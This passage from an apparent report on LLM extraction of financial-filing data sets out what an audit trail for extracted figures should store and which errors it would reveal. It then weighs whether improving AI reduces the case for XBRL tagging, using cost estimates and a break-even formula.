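| Part of the record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Source file and version | Filing number, whether it is an original or an amendment, and a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does |
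| Page and passage | The printed number with its row caption, column heading and unit statement |
| Definition | What the user asked for, such as net sales excluding rent |
| Model and prompt version | Exact model, prompt, settings and date |
| Raw output | The model's full answer, including answers that the software later rejected |
| Changes made | Old and new value for every scale conversion, sign change, repaired quotation or manual correction |
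| Checks | Each rule and its result and, for a blank field, the pages searched |
| Reviewer | Name, time, decision and what the review screen showed |

The raw output is essential because a later run may not reproduce it. Auditors must keep their files for seven years, and a commercial model may be discontinued long before then. Even while the model is available, the same prompt can produce different answers, as Fastabend found with his prototype.

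Storing all this need not take much space. The text of an average annual report is about half a megabyte. If the system asks for 30 fields separately from each of 1,000 reports and saves the whole prompt each time, it stores about 15 gigabytes. If it saves each report once and refers to it by its fingerprint, the reports take up about half a gigabyte.

The next table tests the record against errors from the experiments and incidents described earlier.

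| Error | Would the record reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Fabricated value | Yes, because there is no passage to show |
| Valid answer that a rule threw out, as with Skyworks | Yes, because the raw output survives |
| Repaired quotation with a new meaning | Yes, if a reviewer compares the old and new wording |
| Thousands taken for millions | Yes, if the passage includes the unit statement |
| Last year's column | Yes, if the passage includes the column heading |
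| Total revenue recorded as net sales | Only to a reviewer who compares the caption with the definition |
| Omission because the search missed the page | Only if someone reads beyond the pages searched |
| Wrong tag that the company chose | Only if the record also holds the printed caption |
| Same mistake by several models | No, because their agreement looks like confirmation |
| Misprint in the company's own release, as with Lyft | No, because the record shows a correct copy |

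Column headings and unit statements would make the largest difference, exposing 87% of the wrong values that passed Nandula's quotation checks. If reviewers caught all of these errors, the share of accepted values that were wrong would fall from 15% to about 2%. If they caught only 60%, it would fall to about 7%. In either case, reviewers would have to look at every accepted value, because the quotation checks did not distinguish the wrong values from the correct ones.

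A reviewer's name in the audit trail shows only that someone approved the item. Recording how long each review took and mixing known errors into the queue would give better evidence that reviewers looked at the source.

The audit trail can also end at the vendor. An analyst who downloads Ostrey's EBITDA may be able to record only the database, the date and the value, while the vendor keeps the page, prompt and raw output. A buyer that has to explain its figures to a regulator should ask for the contract to include the source passage.

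### Does better AI make tagging unnecessary?

XBRL tags supply part of this record. Companies pay to add them, but LLMs can increasingly read reports without them. The SEC has asked whether to exempt the smallest companies from tagging.

US law otherwise pushes towards more structured data. The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 requires financial regulators to adopt common standards that make the data they collect machine-readable, and requires the SEC to report regularly to Congress on its use of such data. XBRL International's *The SEC tots up the value of tagged data* (2026) summarises a recent report, in which the SEC cites research finding that machine-readable reports made share prices more informative and narrowed the gap between large and small investors. The research also found that companies' shares became easier to trade and that their cost of capital and audit fees fell.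 The SEC also cites findings that LLMs make far fewer errors with structured data than with PDFs.

According to the same summary, the costs fall mainly on companies and the SEC, and tend to decline as software improves. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, surveyed small US companies in 2018 and found that tagging cost them an average of about $5,500 a year, 45% less than in 2014. That is minor for a large company but noticeable for one with little revenue.

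Whether tagging saves money overall depends on how many people use the data. Let *T* be the yearly cost of tagging one company's reports, *n* the number of users who would otherwise extract the figures themselves, and *c* what each of them saves. Tagging lowers the total cost if

*n* × *c* > *T*.

If *T* is $5,500 and *c* is $50, roughly the cost of an hour of checking, a company needs more than 110 such users. Apple easily has that many, but a company with $10 million in assets may not. The formula leaves out the benefit of fewer errors and the fact that the company bears *T* while the users save *c*.

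Better AI weakens one argument for tagging, because XBRL's main advantage in the test on 5,000 annual reports was avoiding scale errors, which a better model can also avoid. The advantage may last longer in the notes, where scale errors probably did not explain the gap. The SEC would need a new test on small companies' filings to know how much an exemption would reduce accuracy today.

John Turner, the head of XBRL International, makes a case for tagged reports that does not depend on error rates. In XBRL International's *Why AI raises the stakes for auditors* (October 2026), he warns that thousands of AI systems reading the same PDF will produce thousands of private versions of the truth, whereas one tagged report gives everyone the same facts. A tag also records the company's judgement about what a figure means, which a model reading the printed page has to infer. If the tag is wrong, the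 company is responsible for correcting it for everyone.

Turner's organisation promotes the format, and his argument has limits. Fastabend's prototype gave inconsistent answers even though it used tagged data. Tags can also be wrong or unnecessarily customised, and in the US they receive less assurance than the printed accounts. Turner expects auditors to do more of this assurance work and rejects the excuse that a person "trusted the machine".

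XBRL US urged the PCAOB to run AI on tagged filings to find unusual reporting and possible breaches of accounting rules, according to XBRL International's *AI needs better data, not bigger promises* (2026).

AI may also make tagging cheaper, which would weaken the case for the exemption. The models tested in *FinTagging* were poor at choosing tags from the full taxonomy, but a company that already tags its reports can usually start from last year's tags. A model would then only have to suggest changes, which is easier, though an accountant would still need to approve them. If using AI this way cut the yearly cost to $1,000, the break-even point in the example would fall from 110 users to 20.
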